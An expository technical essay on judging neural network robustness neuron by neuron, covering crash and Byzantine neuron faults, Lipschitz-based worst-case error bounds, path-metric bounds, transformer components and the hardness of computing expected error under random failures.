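# Analysing the robustness of neural networks neuron by neuron

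## The black-box problem and the case for studying single neurons

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, nearly identical parts called neurons. Engineers choose how many neurons there are and how they connect, but they do not write rules for the network's behaviour. Instead, a training procedure adjusts a long list of numbers until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Such networks now help to steer cars and diagnose skin cancer, but a network that has passed its tests may still go wrong on an input nobody tried, or after part of its hardware breaks. A network's robustness is how little its output changes, or how rarely it becomes wrong, under a stated kind of disturbance.

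One way to judge a neural network's robustness is to study how a single neuron fails or reacts to disturbances, and infer from this how the whole network will behave. Software testers, designers of fault-tolerant chips, and researchers who prove theorems about networks have all tried versions of this approach. It is appealing because a single neuron, unlike a whole network, is simple enough to test in full.

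### What a neuron is

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights and biases, while the activation function stays as the designer chose it. Neurons stand in layers. In a feed-forward network, the plainest design, the first layer takes in the input (the brightness of each pixel, say), each later layer takes in the activations of the layer before it, and the output is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. In symbols, neuron $j$ of layer $l$ computes

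$$y_j^{(l)} = \varphi\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}^{(l)}\, y_i^{(l-1)} + b_j^{(l)}\Big),$$

where $w_{ji}^{(l)}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ of the previous layer, $b_j^{(l)}$ is the bias and $\varphi$ is the activation function.

Two activation functions are very common. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is $\max(0,x)$, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A neuron with weights 2 and −3, no bias, and inputs 1 and 0.5 has a sum of 0.5, so its output is about 0.62 with a sigmoid and 0.5 with a ReLU. If the second input rises to 1, the sum drops to −1, and the outputs become about 0.27 and 0.

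The sum moved by 1.5 in that example, but the sigmoid's output moved by only 0.35. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor $K$ by which the function can magnify a change in its input, so that $|\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)| \le K|x-y|$ for every $x$ and $y$. For a smooth function it equals the steepest slope. The sigmoid's constant is 1/4, so a change of 1.5 in the sum can move its output by at most 0.375. ReLU's constant is 1. *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) replaces the sigmoid $\varphi(x)$ with $\varphi(4Kx)$, which lets designers choose any $K$ they want. A steeper curve lets a neuron distinguish more sharply between similar inputs, but it also passes on larger errors.

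In a convolutional network, the usual older design for images, the word "neuron" is ambiguous. Each channel in such a network is a grid of activations, produced by applying the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) accepts either a single neuron or a whole channel as a unit of study, and work on image models often treats the channel as the neuron. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui treat each position as a separate neuron, and the network as an ordinary one in which every weight from outside a neuron's small window is 0. A channel on a 28-by-28 grid therefore counts as one neuron when the channel is the unit and as 784 when each position is.

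Transformers, the design behind current language models, cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector of numbers for each. Attention layers move information between tokens. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which sit between the attention layers, process each token on its own, and their hidden units are the neurons. In the notation of *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), an MLP layer computes $m = \phi(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$ from a token's vector $h$, and each coordinate of $m$ is one neuron. This is the formula above, written for a whole layer.

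Many recent models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron forms two weighted sums of the same input, $g$ and $u$, and outputs $\sigma(g)\,u$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. The output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and different kinds of input produce each case, so *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats every such neuron as two features, one per sign. The product also has no single Lipschitz constant, because a small change in $g$ has a larger effect on the output when $|u|$ is larger. Bounds that rely on $K$ therefore apply to these models only if the range of $u$ is limited.

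### Faults inside, changes outside

"Robustness" can mean tolerance of internal faults, such as a dead neuron or a corrupted weight, or tolerance of changed inputs. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui describe internal faults using terms from distributed computing. A neuron suffers a crash failure when it stops sending a signal and outputs 0, and a Byzantine failure when it sends an arbitrary wrong value. Changes to inputs may be random, like noise or blur, or deliberate. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network get it wrong.

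*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that checking robustness to input changes and checking robustness to weight changes are quite different computational problems. When the weights of a ReLU network are fixed and only the input varies, the output is a linear function of the input for any given pattern of on and off neurons. A checker can therefore guess the pattern and settle the rest by linear programming. When the weights can also vary, an unknown weight multiplies an unknown activation from the previous layer, so the problem is no longer linear. Wurm proved that this problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It remains that hard when each weight can vary only within a narrow interval, and even when the neurons apply no nonlinear function, a case in which the input problem is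 easy.

A network can also become more robust to adversarial attacks but less robust to faults in its weights. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then trained it further on adversarial examples. It classified 91% of the digits correctly under an attack that could shift each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then they set growing shares of the weights to zero at random. The adversarially trained networks began to degrade at lower fault rates than ordinarily trained ones, with a visible gap once more than 20% of the weights were zeroed. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because at 40% faults, accuracy averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 31 points over five runs.

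Most of the attention has gone to changed inputs rather than internal faults. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) lists many studies of corrupted inputs but only a few of random noise in the weights. Researchers examine single neurons in both cases. They do so for internal faults because the neuron itself may fail. When the input changes, an altered pixel can affect the output of a feed-forward network only by changing the activations of neurons along the way, and an analyst can measure how much each one changes.

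### Why testing everything fails

The obvious way to measure a neural network's fault tolerance is to crash some of its neurons and observe the output. A network of $N$ neurons has $2^N$ subsets that could fail, and a full test would try each subset on every possible input. For $N = 100$, there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ subsets. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, can take $256^{784}$ forms, or roughly $10^{1888}$, so the full test would need about $10^{1918}$ runs.

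Nearly all of those images are static, and a digit reader's performance on static doesn't matter, so the tester could use only the 60,000 training images in MNIST. At 50 microseconds a run, the job would still take about $10^{23}$ years, trillions of times the age of the universe, and that covers only crashes. A Byzantine neuron can send any value in a continuous range, so its cases cannot be listed.

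The figure of 50 microseconds comes from *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, in which El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) use the counting problem as their motivation. They call measuring robustness by experiment a "quixotic venture" that would require testing every possible failure on every possible input. They imagine a satellite carrying a chip of 150 neurons, of which radiation may destroy 50 over ten years. There are about $2 \times 10^{40}$ ways to lose 50 of the 150. Their own exhaustive tests became impractical at a much smaller scale. Testing every combination of up to five crashes among 48 neurons, on 60,000 images, took about two months, and they estimated that eight crashes would need more than four months on 100 processor cores.

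Having many possible sets of failures doesn't necessarily mean that an algorithm must search them all. A hundred names can be ordered in about $10^{158}$ ways, yet a computer can alphabetise them in an instant, trying only a few orderings. An algorithm might find the worst set of failures just as directly. However, *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) proves that even the average output error under random crashes is NP-hard to compute to within a constant margin. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can do this for every network in time polynomial in the network's size. This result concerns the hardest networks, and the error may be easier to compute for those people actually train.

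### Two senses of "black box"

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault present all this as a response to complaints about the "black box aspect" of neural networks. The counting problem arises for a tester who sees only a network's inputs and outputs, because there are too many cases to try. They instead estimate the network's robustness from its weights and layout, without needing the training data.

One can also deliberately treat the network as a black box and accept a weaker result, as Levene and Harris (2026) do in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*. From the network's behaviour on a data set, they derive a measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper limit on its mean squared error when random noise disturbs the inputs. This takes little computation, but it provides neither certainty nor information about internal faults.

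In its other sense, "black box" means that nobody can tell what the parts do. A network can be opaque even when every weight is open to inspection, because nobody can explain why those weights produce its behaviour. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The AI company Anthropic publishes its work on the subject on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where its researchers write of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

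That last remark is now disputed. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire believes that researchers can now understand most neurons, in models of up to trillions of parameters (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*). *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, reports that neurons can be described concisely and that researchers can predict when they fire. Anthropic is more guarded, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift there from the long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms towards work that could benefit safety sooner.

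The two problems are separable. A bound computed from the weights can be valid even if nobody knows what any single neuron detects, and someone can know that a neuron fires on dogs' ears without knowing how wrong the output becomes when that neuron dies. The problems do overlap in one respect. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of the mechanisms to predict a network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. Anyone who understood a network that well would not need the exhaustive test either.

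### The argument in four premises

Neuron-level analysis of robustness is mainly meant to address the counting problem. The case for it, much of which already appears in the work of El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, rests on four premises.

1. Nobody can search the full space of inputs and faults.
2. What one neuron does is simple, and anyone who has the weights knows it exactly.
3. The effects of disturbances to single neurons combine into a bound or a prediction for the whole network.
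4. The neuron is the unit in which failures occur, or the unit that gives them their structure.

If all four are true, one can judge a network's robustness without the search.

The arithmetic above supports the first premise, and the hardness results support it more strongly. The premise would be refuted by a method that gave exact answers for networks of practical size without checking the cases one by one. Exact verification is an attempt to build such a method.

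Premise 2 is true by construction if we read it narrowly, as a claim that a neuron's activation is a simple, exactly known function of the numbers that arrive at it directly. The same activation can be baffling as a function of the original image if the neuron is deep in a large network, because it then depends on every earlier layer. Oikarinen and colleagues write this second function as $f_k^{0:l}(x)$, the response of neuron $k$ in layer $l$ to the network's input $x$, and their paper is about the difficulty of describing it in words.

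The argument therefore depends on premise 3. This premise is easy to establish for the last layer because the output is a weighted sum. A crashed neuron there removes exactly its activation times its outgoing weight, and the effects of several crashes add up. An error in an earlier layer passes through later neurons, each of which can magnify it, shrink it or cancel it against another error. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui assume the worst case at every step and obtain a guaranteed bound on the output error. But even a correct bound is useless if it allows an error larger than any output the network ever produces. Premise 3 is false if the joint effect of many disturbed neurons is so weakly related to their separate effects that every bound is too loose to use and every prediction is wrong.

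The fourth premise seems to fit neuromorphic chips best, because each neuron in them is a physical circuit that can fail independently. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui had such hardware in mind when they called the single neuron or connection "the unit of failure". On an ordinary computer the network is software, and a fault is more likely to flip a bit in a stored weight or crash the whole machine than to disable a single neuron.

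The premise needs a different defence when the inputs change, because no part of the network has failed. The question is then whether the harmful changes are concentrated in neurons that an analyst can identify. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeat the old point that the concepts a network computes with need not line up with individual neurons. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons. But the same researchers found that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as the learned features that many had adopted instead.

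Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, collect three standard objections to studying single neurons: one neuron fires on several unrelated inputs, the representation of a concept changes from layer to layer, and facts are spread over many neurons. They respond by examining both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the output, and report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Premise 4 fails if faults mostly affect something smaller or larger than a neuron, or if the errors that matter lie along directions that span many neurons.

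## Worst-case bounds on how many neurons can fail

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui tried to establish premise 3 with a formula that gives an upper bound on how far a network's output can move, whatever the input is and whichever neurons fail. The formula uses the network's weights, its layout and the number of neurons that fail in each layer, and computing it takes one pass through the weights. The bound can be low enough to be useful for shallow networks with small weights, but it is usually far too high for deep ones.

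### The network as a distributed system

This approach comes from distributed computing, which studies systems of machines that cooperate by exchanging messages, some of which machines may fail. The approach treats neurons as the machines and the connections between them, which El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call synapses, as the channels that carry messages. Engineers more often protect a network by running copies of the whole program on several computers, which guards against the loss of a computer but not of a single neuron on a neuromorphic chip.

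They also assume nothing about the training method and rule out repair. A damaged network can often recover with more training, but a flight controller can't stop to retrain in mid-air. The question is then how many neurons a finished network can lose and still be accurate enough for its job.

A network can lose neurons and still do its job only if it has spare capacity, or over-provisioning. Real networks have it because their designers can't identify the smallest network that would do the job. To do so, they would need to know the function that the network is meant to approximate, and in machine learning they know that function only at the training examples. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui measure over-provisioning in accuracy rather than in neurons. Suppose the job requires an output within $\epsilon$ of the target function $F$ at every input, and the intact network stays within a smaller distance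 $\epsilon'$. The difference $\epsilon - \epsilon'$ is an error budget that failures can use up.

### One layer

In a network with a single hidden layer of $N$ neurons, the output is $F_{neu}(X) = \sum_i w_i\, y_i(X)$, where each activation $y_i$ lies between 0 and 1 if the neurons are sigmoids. When a set $I$ of $N_{fail}$ neurons crashes, the output loses exactly the terms that belong to $I$. The triangle inequality (the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes) then gives

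$$|F - F_{fail}| \;\le\; |F - F_{neu}| + |F_{neu} - F_{fail}| \;\le\; \epsilon' + \sum_{i \in I} |w_i|\, y_i \;\le\; \epsilon' + N_{fail}\, w_m,$$

where $w_m$ is the largest output weight in absolute value. The right-hand side is no more than $\epsilon$ as long as

$$N_{fail} \le \frac{\epsilon - \epsilon'}{w_m}.$$

Suppose a network must be accurate to within 0.10, is already accurate to within 0.04, and has a largest weight of 0.01. Crashes can then add up to 0.06 of error, and each adds at most 0.01, so the network can lose any 0.06/0.01 = 6 neurons. If the layer has 100 neurons, there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose those 6, and this one division covers all of them on every possible input.

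A seventh crash breaks the requirement only if all seven neurons have weights close to 0.01 and fire close to 1 on the same input, and the intact network's output on that input is already wrong by 0.04 in the same direction as the error the crashes cause.

The bound $\epsilon'$ must hold at every input, which no finite test set can show, because the values of $F$ at finitely many inputs don't determine its values elsewhere. The bound on the effect of crashes follows from the weights alone. Six crashes move the output by at most 0.06 from the intact network's output, whether or not that output was correct.

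El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also use the result to speed up chips whose neurons run at different speeds. A neuron that can tolerate losing six signals can count the six slowest as 0 instead of waiting for them.

### Many layers

A failure in an early layer also disturbs the healthy neurons downstream, which then pass on wrong values of their own. Let $L$ be the number of layers, $N_l$ the number of neurons in layer $l$, $f_l$ the number of those that fail, and $w_m^{(l)}$ the largest absolute weight on the connections into layer $l$, with the output node counted as layer $L+1$. Let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, and $C$ the furthest that a failing neuron's signal can be from the correct one. Write $g_j = K\,(N_j - f_j)\,w_m^{(j)}$ for the most by which layer $j$ can magnify an error that passes through it. The forward error propagation, or Fep, is

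$$Fep = C\, w_m^{(L+1)} \sum_{l=1}^{L} f_l \; g_{l+1}\, g_{l+2} \cdots g_L,$$

and the output error is never larger than this. Each term of the sum covers the errors that start in one layer, and the last term has no factors $g$ because those errors go straight to the output. In every later layer, an error reaches all the healthy neurons, and each of them can multiply it by at most the largest weight and by $K$.

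The proof is by induction on the number of layers. With one layer, the formula reduces to $C f_1 w_m^{(2)}$, which is the bound above with $C$ in place of 1. Now suppose that it holds for $L$ layers, and add another. Each neuron in the new layer sums the signals of the layer before it, just as the output node of an $L$-layer network does, so its sum is wrong by at most some amount $E$ that the formula already supplies. A healthy neuron turns this into an error of at most $KE$ in its activation, and a failing neuron is wrong by at most $C$. The output error is therefore at most

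$$w_m^{(L+2)} \big[ f_{L+1}\, C + (N_{L+1} - f_{L+1})\, K E \big],$$

and writing out $E$ gives the formula for $L+1$ layers.

A network tolerates a given pattern of failures if $Fep < \epsilon - \epsilon'$. The pattern must include the number of failed neurons in each layer, because the total alone doesn't determine $Fep$. An example is a network with three layers of 100 neurons, every maximum weight equal to 0.05 and $C = 1$, in which one neuron fails.

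| Layer of the failed neuron | Bound with $K = 0.25$ | Bound with $K = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Third (next to the output) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| First | 0.078 | 1.25 |

With an error budget of 0.06, the network with $K = 0.25$ is guaranteed to tolerate the loss of one neuron from its last layer, but not from either of the other two. With $K = 1$, the bound for the first layer is larger than the range of the target function, which runs from 0 to 1.

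Each layer that an error crosses multiplies the bound by roughly $K \cdot N \cdot w_m$. This product is 1.25 in the middle column and 5 in the right-hand one, so the bound grows with each layer in both. If the maximum weights were 0.03 and $K$ were 0.25, the product would be 0.75, and a first-layer failure would have the smallest bound, about 0.017. When the product is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with depth. In a twenty-layer version of the same network, the bound for a first-layer failure is about 3.5 with $K = 0.25$ and about $9.5 \times 10^{11}$ with $K = 1$. But 100 activations between 0 and 1, with output weights of at most 0.05, can't change the output by more than 5.

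In their follow-up with Rouault, El Mhamdi and colleagues measured the effect of depth in small random networks with four neurons per layer. When $K$ was below about 1, a crash further from the output did less damage on average, and when $K$ was higher, it did more. The worst-case formula puts this reversal at a much lower $K$. They drew the weights from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 5, so $K \cdot N \cdot w_m$ would almost always exceed 1 before $K$ reached 0.1. The formula does not account for the fact that real errors often have opposite signs and partly cancel, or that a sigmoid far from its steep middle section passes on very little error.

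A designer can lower the bound by adding neurons, for example by replacing each neuron with ten copies and dividing the weights on its outgoing connections by ten. The network computes the same function and $N \cdot w_m$ is unchanged, but each neuron has a tenth of the influence, so the 0.078 in the table becomes 0.0078. This requires ten times as many neurons and a hundred times as many connections between hidden layers. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui state the general result that, for any pattern of failures and any required accuracy, some network is robust enough.

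Lowering $K$ also helps, but it can make training much harder. When El Mhamdi and colleagues trained networks with $K$ close to 0, they had still not learned to recognise digits after well over a thousand passes through the data. For values between 0.1 and 0.3, the standard deviation of training time across runs was about as large as the mean, so it is hard to say exactly how much training time a given amount of robustness requires.

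### Byzantine neurons, faulty connections and rounding

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui define $C$ as a limit on the value that a faulty neuron can send, but their proof needs a limit on the deviation, the difference between the value sent and the correct one. Suppose a neuron should send 1 and sends −1. The value is within a limit of 1, but the signal is wrong by 2, and the output moves by twice as much as the formula would allow with $C = 1$. The formula is correct if $C$ is the largest deviation, as defined above. A crashed sigmoid neuron deviates by at most 1, so $C = 1$ is right for crashes. For a Byzantine neuron that can send anything between $-V$ and $V$ in place of a value between 0 and 1, $C$ should be $V + 1$.

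If there is no limit on the values a Byzantine neuron can send, no network tolerates even one. A faulty neuron in the last layer sends its signal straight into the output sum. Even if its weight is only 0.001, a value of 1,000 adds 1 to the output, and larger values can add any amount. A faulty neuron in an earlier layer of a sigmoid network can do only limited harm, because the activations after it stay between 0 and 1 whatever it sends. But a network counts as tolerant only if it survives the failure of any neuron, including those in the last layer.

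El Mhamdi and Guerraoui therefore assume that synapses have a limited capacity, and cite work in biophysics and neuroscience on the limits of real synapses. On a digital chip, the number format sets a limit, but it can be too large to be useful. The largest finite 32-bit floating-point number, for example, is about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. A circuit that clips every signal to the range from 0 to 1 would bring $C$ back to 1.

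The same method covers faulty connections. If a connection corrupts the value it carries by at most $C$, the sum at the receiving neuron is wrong by at most $C w_m$, and that neuron's activation by at most $K C w_m$. In the example with $K = 0.25$, one faulty connection between the second and third layers moves the output by at most 0.000625. The bound for a failed neuron in the second layer is a hundred times larger because that neuron has a hundred outgoing connections.

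The published formula for several faulty connections needs a correction. It subtracts the number of faulty connections into a layer from the number of neurons that pass errors on. But a neuron with one faulty incoming connection still passes on errors from its other connections, and a layer can easily have more faulty connections than neurons, which would make the difference negative. Using the full number of neurons instead is safe.

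Rounding is a fault that affects every neuron slightly. Chips that store activations with fewer bits need less memory, and El Mhamdi and Guerraoui show that if every neuron in layer $l$ is wrong by at most $\lambda_l$, the output error is at most

$$w_m^{(L+1)} \sum_{l=1}^{L} N_l\, \lambda_l \; G_{l+1} \cdots G_L,$$

where $G_j = K N_j\, w_m^{(j)}$ is the magnification in layer $j$ when all its neurons pass errors on.

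With 8 bits there are 256 levels between 0 and 1, so rounding to the nearest one changes an activation by at most about 0.002. In the three-layer example, this makes the bound 0.037 with $K = 0.25$ and 0.30 with $K = 1$. With 16 bits, the bounds drop to about 0.00015 and 0.0012. The real effect should be smaller than the bound, because 300 rounding errors are unlikely to all add up in the same direction, but a designer who finds the bound acceptable doesn't need to test this.

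### What "tight" means

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call their bounds tight, which in mathematics means that no smaller bound would hold for every network the theorem covers, because the error in some of them gets arbitrarily close to the bound. The error of the network on a particular chip need not come close. For it to approach Fep, the failing neurons must all have the largest weight and deviate by the full $C$, every healthy neuron downstream must operate at the steepest point of its activation function, every connection along the way must have the largest weight in its layer, and all the errors must push in the same direction.

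In their 2019 paper on random failures, El-Mhamdi and colleagues judged the worst-case bound to be tight for networks with the fewest neurons, which have no spare capacity and so can't tolerate losing a neuron anyway. They also considered a bound related to Fep that multiplies together a measure of each layer's overall strength, and judged it loose because it grows exponentially with depth. They trained sigmoid networks of about 100 neurons while switching neurons off at random, using different rates for different networks, and tested whether various measures could rank the networks by that rate. Ranking them by the expected error from the worst-case formula put about 25% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for guessing.

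Much of the slack comes from using only the largest weight in each layer. Consider a single layer with one output weight of 0.05 and all the others 0.001, and a budget of 0.06. Dividing 0.06 by 0.05 gives 1.2, so the theorem guarantees that the network survives one crash. But only one neuron can do that much damage. Adding up the largest weights in order gives 0.05 plus ten times 0.001, so the network in fact survives any 11 crashes. The slides for a 2016 talk by El Mhamdi and Guerraoui describe uneven weights as creating a "single point of failure", and the bound in effect treats every neuron as if it were that point. (Whether neurons with large weights really are the important ones is a matter for ablation experiments.)

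The formula can also overcount neurons in convolutional networks. A neuron that takes input from a 3-by-3 window of a 28-by-28 grid receives errors from at most 9 neurons, not 784. Using 9 in the product lowers the bound by a factor of about 87 for each such layer, and the bound still holds.

ReLU networks pose a different difficulty. A crashed neuron removes its whole activation, and a ReLU's activation has no maximum, so $C$ has to be found another way. One option is to propagate the largest possible input through the weights layer by layer, but this yields another product that grows with depth. Measuring the largest activation on a data set gives a much smaller number, but the guarantee then covers only inputs in that set. In the random ReLU networks of El Mhamdi and colleagues, the worst combination of crashes did about a hundred times more damage on the worst input than on the average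 one, so even a perfect worst-case bound would be a poor guide to the damage in ordinary use.

### Sharper bounds from paths

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, remove several of these defects at once. A path in their sense starts at an input or at a neuron's bias, runs from neuron to neuron, and ends at the output. Its strength is the product of the absolute weights (and of the bias, if it starts at one) along the way. They prove a general theorem about changes to weights. A crash amounts to setting all of a neuron's outgoing weights to zero, and for that case the theorem gives

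$$|F_{neu}(X) - F_{fail}(X)| \;\le\; \max(1, \|X\|_\infty) \sum_{p} |\text{product of weights along } p|,$$

where the sum runs over all paths through at least one crashed neuron, and $\|X\|_\infty$ is the largest number in the input. The early part of each path limits how active the crashed neuron could have been, so there is no need for a separate $C$.

The bound now uses each weight's actual size instead of the maximum. Suppose that in the three-layer example the average absolute weight is 0.01, a fifth of the maximum, and that large and small weights are well mixed. With $K = 1$, a failure in the first layer then contributes about 0.01 per unit of the neuron's activation instead of 1.25, a 125-fold reduction. Each extra layer increases this reduction by another factor of five.

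The path bound is also the same for any two ReLU networks that differ only by rescaling. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change what the network computes. It can change the network's largest weights, though, so a bound based on them can change too. Gonon and colleagues show that such rescaling can make older bounds arbitrarily bad.

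One run of a suitably modified network gives the total strength of all its paths, which are far too numerous to list. The run took 15 milliseconds for ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 12 million weights. A second run without the crashed neurons gives the total strength of the remaining paths, and the difference between the two totals is the sum in the bound. The method covers standard image networks with skip connections and pooling, but not attention. It requires that no weight changes sign, so it suits crashes better than Byzantine faults.

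In every architecture, some choice of weights attains this worst-case bound, but a trained network's error may be far below it because the absolute values ignore cancellation between positive and negative paths. Gonon and colleagues tested using the bound to choose which weights to delete from ResNet-18. After retraining, the network was as accurate as one with its smallest weights deleted. This shows that the bound ranks weights sensibly, but not that it is close to the true error.

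Classifiers need a slightly different guarantee: that the highest score stays highest. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) bounds how much the gap between two classes' scores can change when every weight in a layer may shift by up to a fixed amount. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) instead calculates how large a change in the weights must be before it can alter the classifier's answer. It also notes that the 2021 bound contains a product over all the layers after the disturbed one, and so has the same problem with depth.

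### Transformers

A transformer has three components that Fep doesn't cover. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the mathematical results on each kind of component. The activation functions are not an obstacle: GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.13.

Residual connections are a mild problem. Each attention or MLP layer adds its result to the vector it received, so if the layer alone can magnify a change by at most $K$, the sum can magnify it by up to $1 + K$. If $K = 1$, the bound doubles with each addition. A model with 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers has 24 additions, which multiply the bound by $2^{24}$, or about 17 million.

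Attention is worse, because standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant. It mixes information from different tokens in proportions that depend on products of the tokens' vectors. The effect of a small change to one vector therefore depends on how large the others are, and is unbounded unless their size is limited. With such a limit, an early bound grows with the square of the number of tokens and a later one with the square root. For an image cut into 196 pieces, those factors are about 38,000 and 14. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) goes further by accounting for how attention is spread over the tokens. Its bound was the tightest of those compared in every layer of ViT-L, a large image transformer, on 5,000 images. But it describes small changes around a particular input, while a worst-case guarantee has to cover large failures on every input.

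Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that it has a Lipschitz constant, but describes its own bound as loose. When a vector's entries are nearly equal, the layer divides by something close to zero, and only a small constant added to the variance keeps the result finite. With a typical constant of $10^{-5}$, normalisation can magnify a change about 300 times. However, normalisation also limits the size of its output. A Byzantine neuron in a transformer that normalises before its final step therefore can't push the output to infinity, though it can still drown out everything else in the vector.

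In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to build transformers with small bounds. They removed layer normalisation, rescaled the attention, replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, and limited the size of every weight matrix throughout training. Their bounds concern changes to the input, but an error in an early neuron changes the input to later layers, so the same multiplication applies.

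This worked well on a small scale. A three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare had a Lipschitz bound below 2 and reached 60% accuracy. Two small image classifiers had the same accuracy, about 45%, with bounds of 15 and 7,619, and the one with the lower bound withstood adversarial attacks better. So good performance doesn't always require a huge bound, and the size of the bound depends partly on the training method.

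The method stopped working well at 145 million parameters, which is still tiny by current standards. A model with a bound of 10 reached only 21% accuracy on internet text, against 39% for an ordinary model of that size. To match the ordinary model, Newhouse and colleagues had to relax the limits on the weights until the bound reached $10^{264}$. The largest activation in that model on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, so it was operating far from its worst case. If every layer contributed equally to the bound, the layers after a neuron halfway through the network would still contribute a factor of $10^{132}$.

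No useful worst-case bound on neuron failures exists yet for a modern transformer. Tighter methods track each neuron's possible range over a limited set of inputs, but their guarantees don't cover every input. Premise 3 holds in the sense that the effects of single failures combine into a valid bound. In shallow networks with small weights, that bound can be enough to determine whether a chip is safe. In deep networks, it assumes that errors reinforce one another in a way that probably never happens, and random failures usually do far less damage.

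## Random failures and hardware faults

Radiation and wear disable neurons regardless of how much damage their loss does, so the worst case may be extremely unlikely. If failures are random, it makes more sense to estimate the average error and how often the error exceeds a limit. Simple formulas can give both for a chip whose neurons fail rarely and independently. But most of the faults that engineers have found in the GPUs that run large language models aren't rare, independent neuron failures.

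### From the worst set to a random set

In 2017, El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced the worst case with an average. In their definition, a network tolerates $N_{fail}$ crashes on average if its error, averaged over all inputs and all sets of $N_{fail}$ neurons, is at most $\epsilon$. With one hidden layer, this is true whenever

$$N_{fail} \le \frac{\epsilon - \epsilon'}{C\, w_{av}},$$

where $w_{av}$ is the mean absolute output weight and $C$ is the largest activation. The worst-case condition has the largest weight in place of the mean. The network in the earlier example, with an error budget of 0.06, can lose any 6 neurons for certain. If its mean weight is 0.002, it can lose 30 on average.

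For deeper networks, they put mean weights into the Fep formula in the same way. They present the result as an upper bound, but it can be too low. Suppose a first-layer neuron with activation 1 feeds two ReLU neurons through weights of 2 and 0, and these feed the output through weights of 2 and 0. Crashing the first neuron changes the output by 4. The mean weight is 1 in both layers, so the formula gives only 2. The formula underestimates the change because the neuron with the large incoming weight also has the large outgoing one.

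The formula did work as a safe estimate in the digit-reading networks tested. It correctly predicted that a network trained in the ordinary way could not lose three neurons and keep its average error below 0.15. It also predicted that three other networks, all trained with dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training, could do so.

An average can hide rare disasters, so in 2019 El-Mhamdi and colleagues adopted a stricter definition. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which crashes increase the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. A network is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-fault tolerant if

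$$P(\Delta \ge \varepsilon) \le \delta.$$

The probability is over both the random input and the random crashes, and each neuron in layer $l$ crashes independently with probability $p_l$. This model can describe a large batch of chips with permanent faults, or a single chip whose neurons fail occasionally.

### Why the exact answer is hard to compute

The expected error is a sum over all $2^n$ sets of neurons that might crash. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the integers in a list add up to 0, to show that no shortcut works for every network. They feed the integers into a small network and let each input crash at random. One neuron fires if the sum of the remaining inputs is at least 0, another fires if it is at most 0, and a third fires only if both do.

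If the full list does not add up to 0, the intact network outputs 0. A crash then changes the output only when the surviving integers add up to 0. This always happens when every input crashes, which has probability $p^M$ for $M$ integers. If the expected error is above $p^M$, the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for computing expected errors would therefore also solve subset-sum quickly, and subset-sum is NP-hard.

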